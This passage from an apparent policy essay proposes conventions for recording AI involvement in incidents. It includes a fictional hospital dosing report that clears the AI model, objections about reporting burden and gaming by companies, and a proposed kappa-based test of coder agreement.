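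Each of the November outages would get its own record, and most would not be AI incidents. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix and said it did not stem from "AI / agents". The NSA said its network went down during routine maintenance. Clayton said that patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had left some systems, including the NSA's, unable to restart. The two statements are compatible, since installing patches is maintenance. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, so the NSA's record would include AI as background.

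AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) blurs the distinction in its headline, since "AI-driven" could mean that AI found the flaws or that AI wrote the fixes. Only AI-written fixes would trigger a report. Walker notes that AI also helps engineers write code faster than reviewers can comfortably check it. If a faulty change written this way caused one of the outages, the record would list the AI system that wrote it, the reviewer who approved it, and how long the reviewer had to check it.

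### A specimen report

This sample report covers the fictional hospital case, in which a correct morphine dose of 5 mg became an order for 100 mg. The hospital files it as an initial report, so some entries are still unknown.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by | The hospital; it has invited the vendor and the model's developer to file their own | Known |
| Reason for reporting | An AI assistant recommended the dose behind the order | Known |
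| Harm | One patient with permanent brain damage | Known |
| Harmful action | An order for 5 ml of concentrate instead of 5 mg of morphine | Known |
| Issued by | The AI model, which gave the correct dose | Known |
| Passed on by | The vendor's integration software, which dropped the unit; the hospital's ordering screen, which added millilitres | Known |
| Approved by | A nurse, who could refuse the order | Known |
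| What the nurse knew | The screen showed 5 ml, with no sign that the model had written mg | Estimated |
| Time the nurse had | The shift was busy; the log will show how long the order was open | Unknown |
| Could have blocked it | A dose limit on the screen; a pharmacist's check | Unknown whether either existed |
| Left out | The model developer's training staff, because the model's answer was right | Known |
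| Finding: model | No problem found | Known |
| Finding: system | No problem found in the prompts or filters | Estimated |
| Finding: product | The integration software sent a dose without its unit | Known |
| Finding: deployment | The screen assumed millilitres in a hospital that stocks a strong concentrate | Known |
| Parts that didn't fit | The integration software and the ordering screen | Known |
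| Interaction failure? | Only if neither specification called for a unit | Unknown |
| Start and end | From the installation of the software to the end of the emergency; the patient's injury continues | Known |
| Why it stops there | Vendor and hospital could each have tested the software with this screen; staffing is background | Estimated |
| Shares of blame | None given | |

The vendor might file a narrower report that ends when its software sends the number, and give the screen's default unit as the cause. A reader could compare the two reports and see that both parties accept that the unit was missing but disagree about whose job it was to supply it. The separate component logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would show where the unit disappeared, and the specifications and contract would show who had agreed to send it.

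The form identifies the nurse only by role, but it doesn't excuse the approval. If the follow-up report shows that the nurse dismissed a clear overdose warning on the screen, the entry on what the nurse knew would change, and the hospital might reasonably judge the approval more harshly.

### Objections

Regulators may worry about receiving too many trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and they warn against setting thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system. For now, the conventions address this concern adequately because they leave each law's threshold for harm unchanged and keep near-miss reporting voluntary unless a law already requires it. But if nearly every office program eventually includes an AI system, AI involvement will no longer identify a distinct class of events, and regulators will need a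 stricter trigger for reporting.

Companies may object that a component list reveals trade secrets. The list names only the parts and what they do, and sensitive logs stay with the company until an investigator asks for them, but a supplier's identity can itself be confidential. Some logs also won't exist for investigators to request. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers agreements under which they don't store the data, and Wei and Heim add that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

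Some filers will manipulate the component list. Companies have exploited vague reporting rules before. Several US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies didn't report thefts even when the encryption key was stolen too. A study cited by Wei and Heim found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed the loophole, so clear rules can help. A rival report can also help if its filer knows what the first one left out, but often nobody outside the company knows. In the Kiro outage, Amazon built the agent, set the permissions, employed the engineer and ran the service that broke. Employees told the Financial Times about that outage, so confidential filings by employees might fill the gap. This is still the weakest of the five replies, because the conventions work worst where one company controls everything.

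AI makers may call an involvement test unfair, because it would put a model that gave the right dose into a database of AI incidents. But the hospital's record explicitly clears the model, and a company should prefer that to a news report that doesn't. Medical-device makers already file reports under a rule that a report is not in itself an admission. These points answer the objection for regulators and courts, but only weakly for public opinion, because journalists quote totals, and a headline about "10,000 AI incidents" would not mention that the AI worked properly in half of them. Databases could publish the findings next to every total, but people may not read them.

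The burden on small firms is the hardest to judge, because nobody has measured it. Amazon says it already reviews its operational incidents whether or not they affected customers, so a large company could probably fill in the form from its own files. A clinic with three suppliers would have to ask each of them for the information. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered ways of tracing a model's outputs downstream. Small firms could also inherit a provider's obligations, because the EU's incident rules, according to Freshfields, transfer them to a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours.

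Allowing "unknown" as an answer keeps the first report short, but follow-up reports could still take days. The firm may also have to file elsewhere. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents in the United States, across 22 agencies. A new form that replaced none of the old ones would add to that burden.

### A test of the conventions

If the conventions work, people who read the same evidence should agree more often on how to classify it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 incidents involving children and AI. They reached acceptable agreement on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on the kind of failure. A good rulebook seems to help. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four types of root cause, after raters tested and revised a draft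 rulebook.

The comparison group also needs a rulebook, because almost any rulebook might raise agreement. The test would recruit 20 coders who had no part in writing the conventions and randomly divide them into two groups of ten. One group would use the conventions, and the other would use the template by Sidhu and colleagues together with the OECD's definition. Both would get the same amount of training. The groups must be separate because coders who have learned the conventions can't forget them before a second round with the other rulebook.

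The organisers would prepare files on 120 events, each with the same documents for everyone. Each coder would read 60 of them, so that five people in each group judge every event. At 20 minutes per file, the whole test would take 400 hours of coding. Everyone would answer two main questions:

- Is this an AI incident?
- Did the deployment contribute to the harm, as distinct from the product?

The answer to each is yes or no. Coders would also list the components involved.

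About half of the events should be ones in which AI was present or under suspicion but took no part in the harmful action. Otherwise the score becomes misleading. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of events on which two coders agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 85% of events. If each answers "yes" half the time, Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If each answers "yes" 90% of the time, Pₑ is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.17, even though they still agree on 85% of events. Coders applying an involvement test to a database of AI incidents will often answer "yes", so a sample taken only from such a database would make the conventions look unreliable even if coders usually agreed.

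The conventions would succeed if they raised kappa, averaged over all pairs of coders in a group, by at least 0.15 on both main questions, with a 95% confidence interval for each gain that excludes zero. The group using the conventions should also reach at least 0.61, where "substantial" agreement begins on the scale used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). A gain of 0.15 would lift a score from the middle of the "moderate" band into the "substantial" one. A gain below 0.05 on either question or a doubling of the time per file would count as failure. Any result in between would justify revising the conventions and trying again.

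A smaller test could easily mislead. With only one pair of coders per group and a kappa near 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.22 even with 120 events, which is larger than the gain the test is meant to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement, but only between its author and one other coder on 20 incidents. The organisers should also publish the score for every question, because averages can hide low scores. The two annotators in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reached a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.17 on one category.

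The Jaccard index is a suitable measure for the component lists. It divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If one coder lists the model, the software and the nurse, and another lists the model, the software and the screen, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Three coders who applied the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) to five AI security incidents averaged 0.71 on their tags, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

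Coders can also agree on a wrong answer, so about 20 of the files should contain only early news reports of events that an official body later investigated. The organisers could then check whether the coders listed the components that the investigators found to matter. For another 20 files, the organisers could write two versions with identical facts, one in the style of a company's press release and one in the style of a victim's lawyer, and give each coder only one. If the conventions work, the verdict should depend less on which version a coder read.
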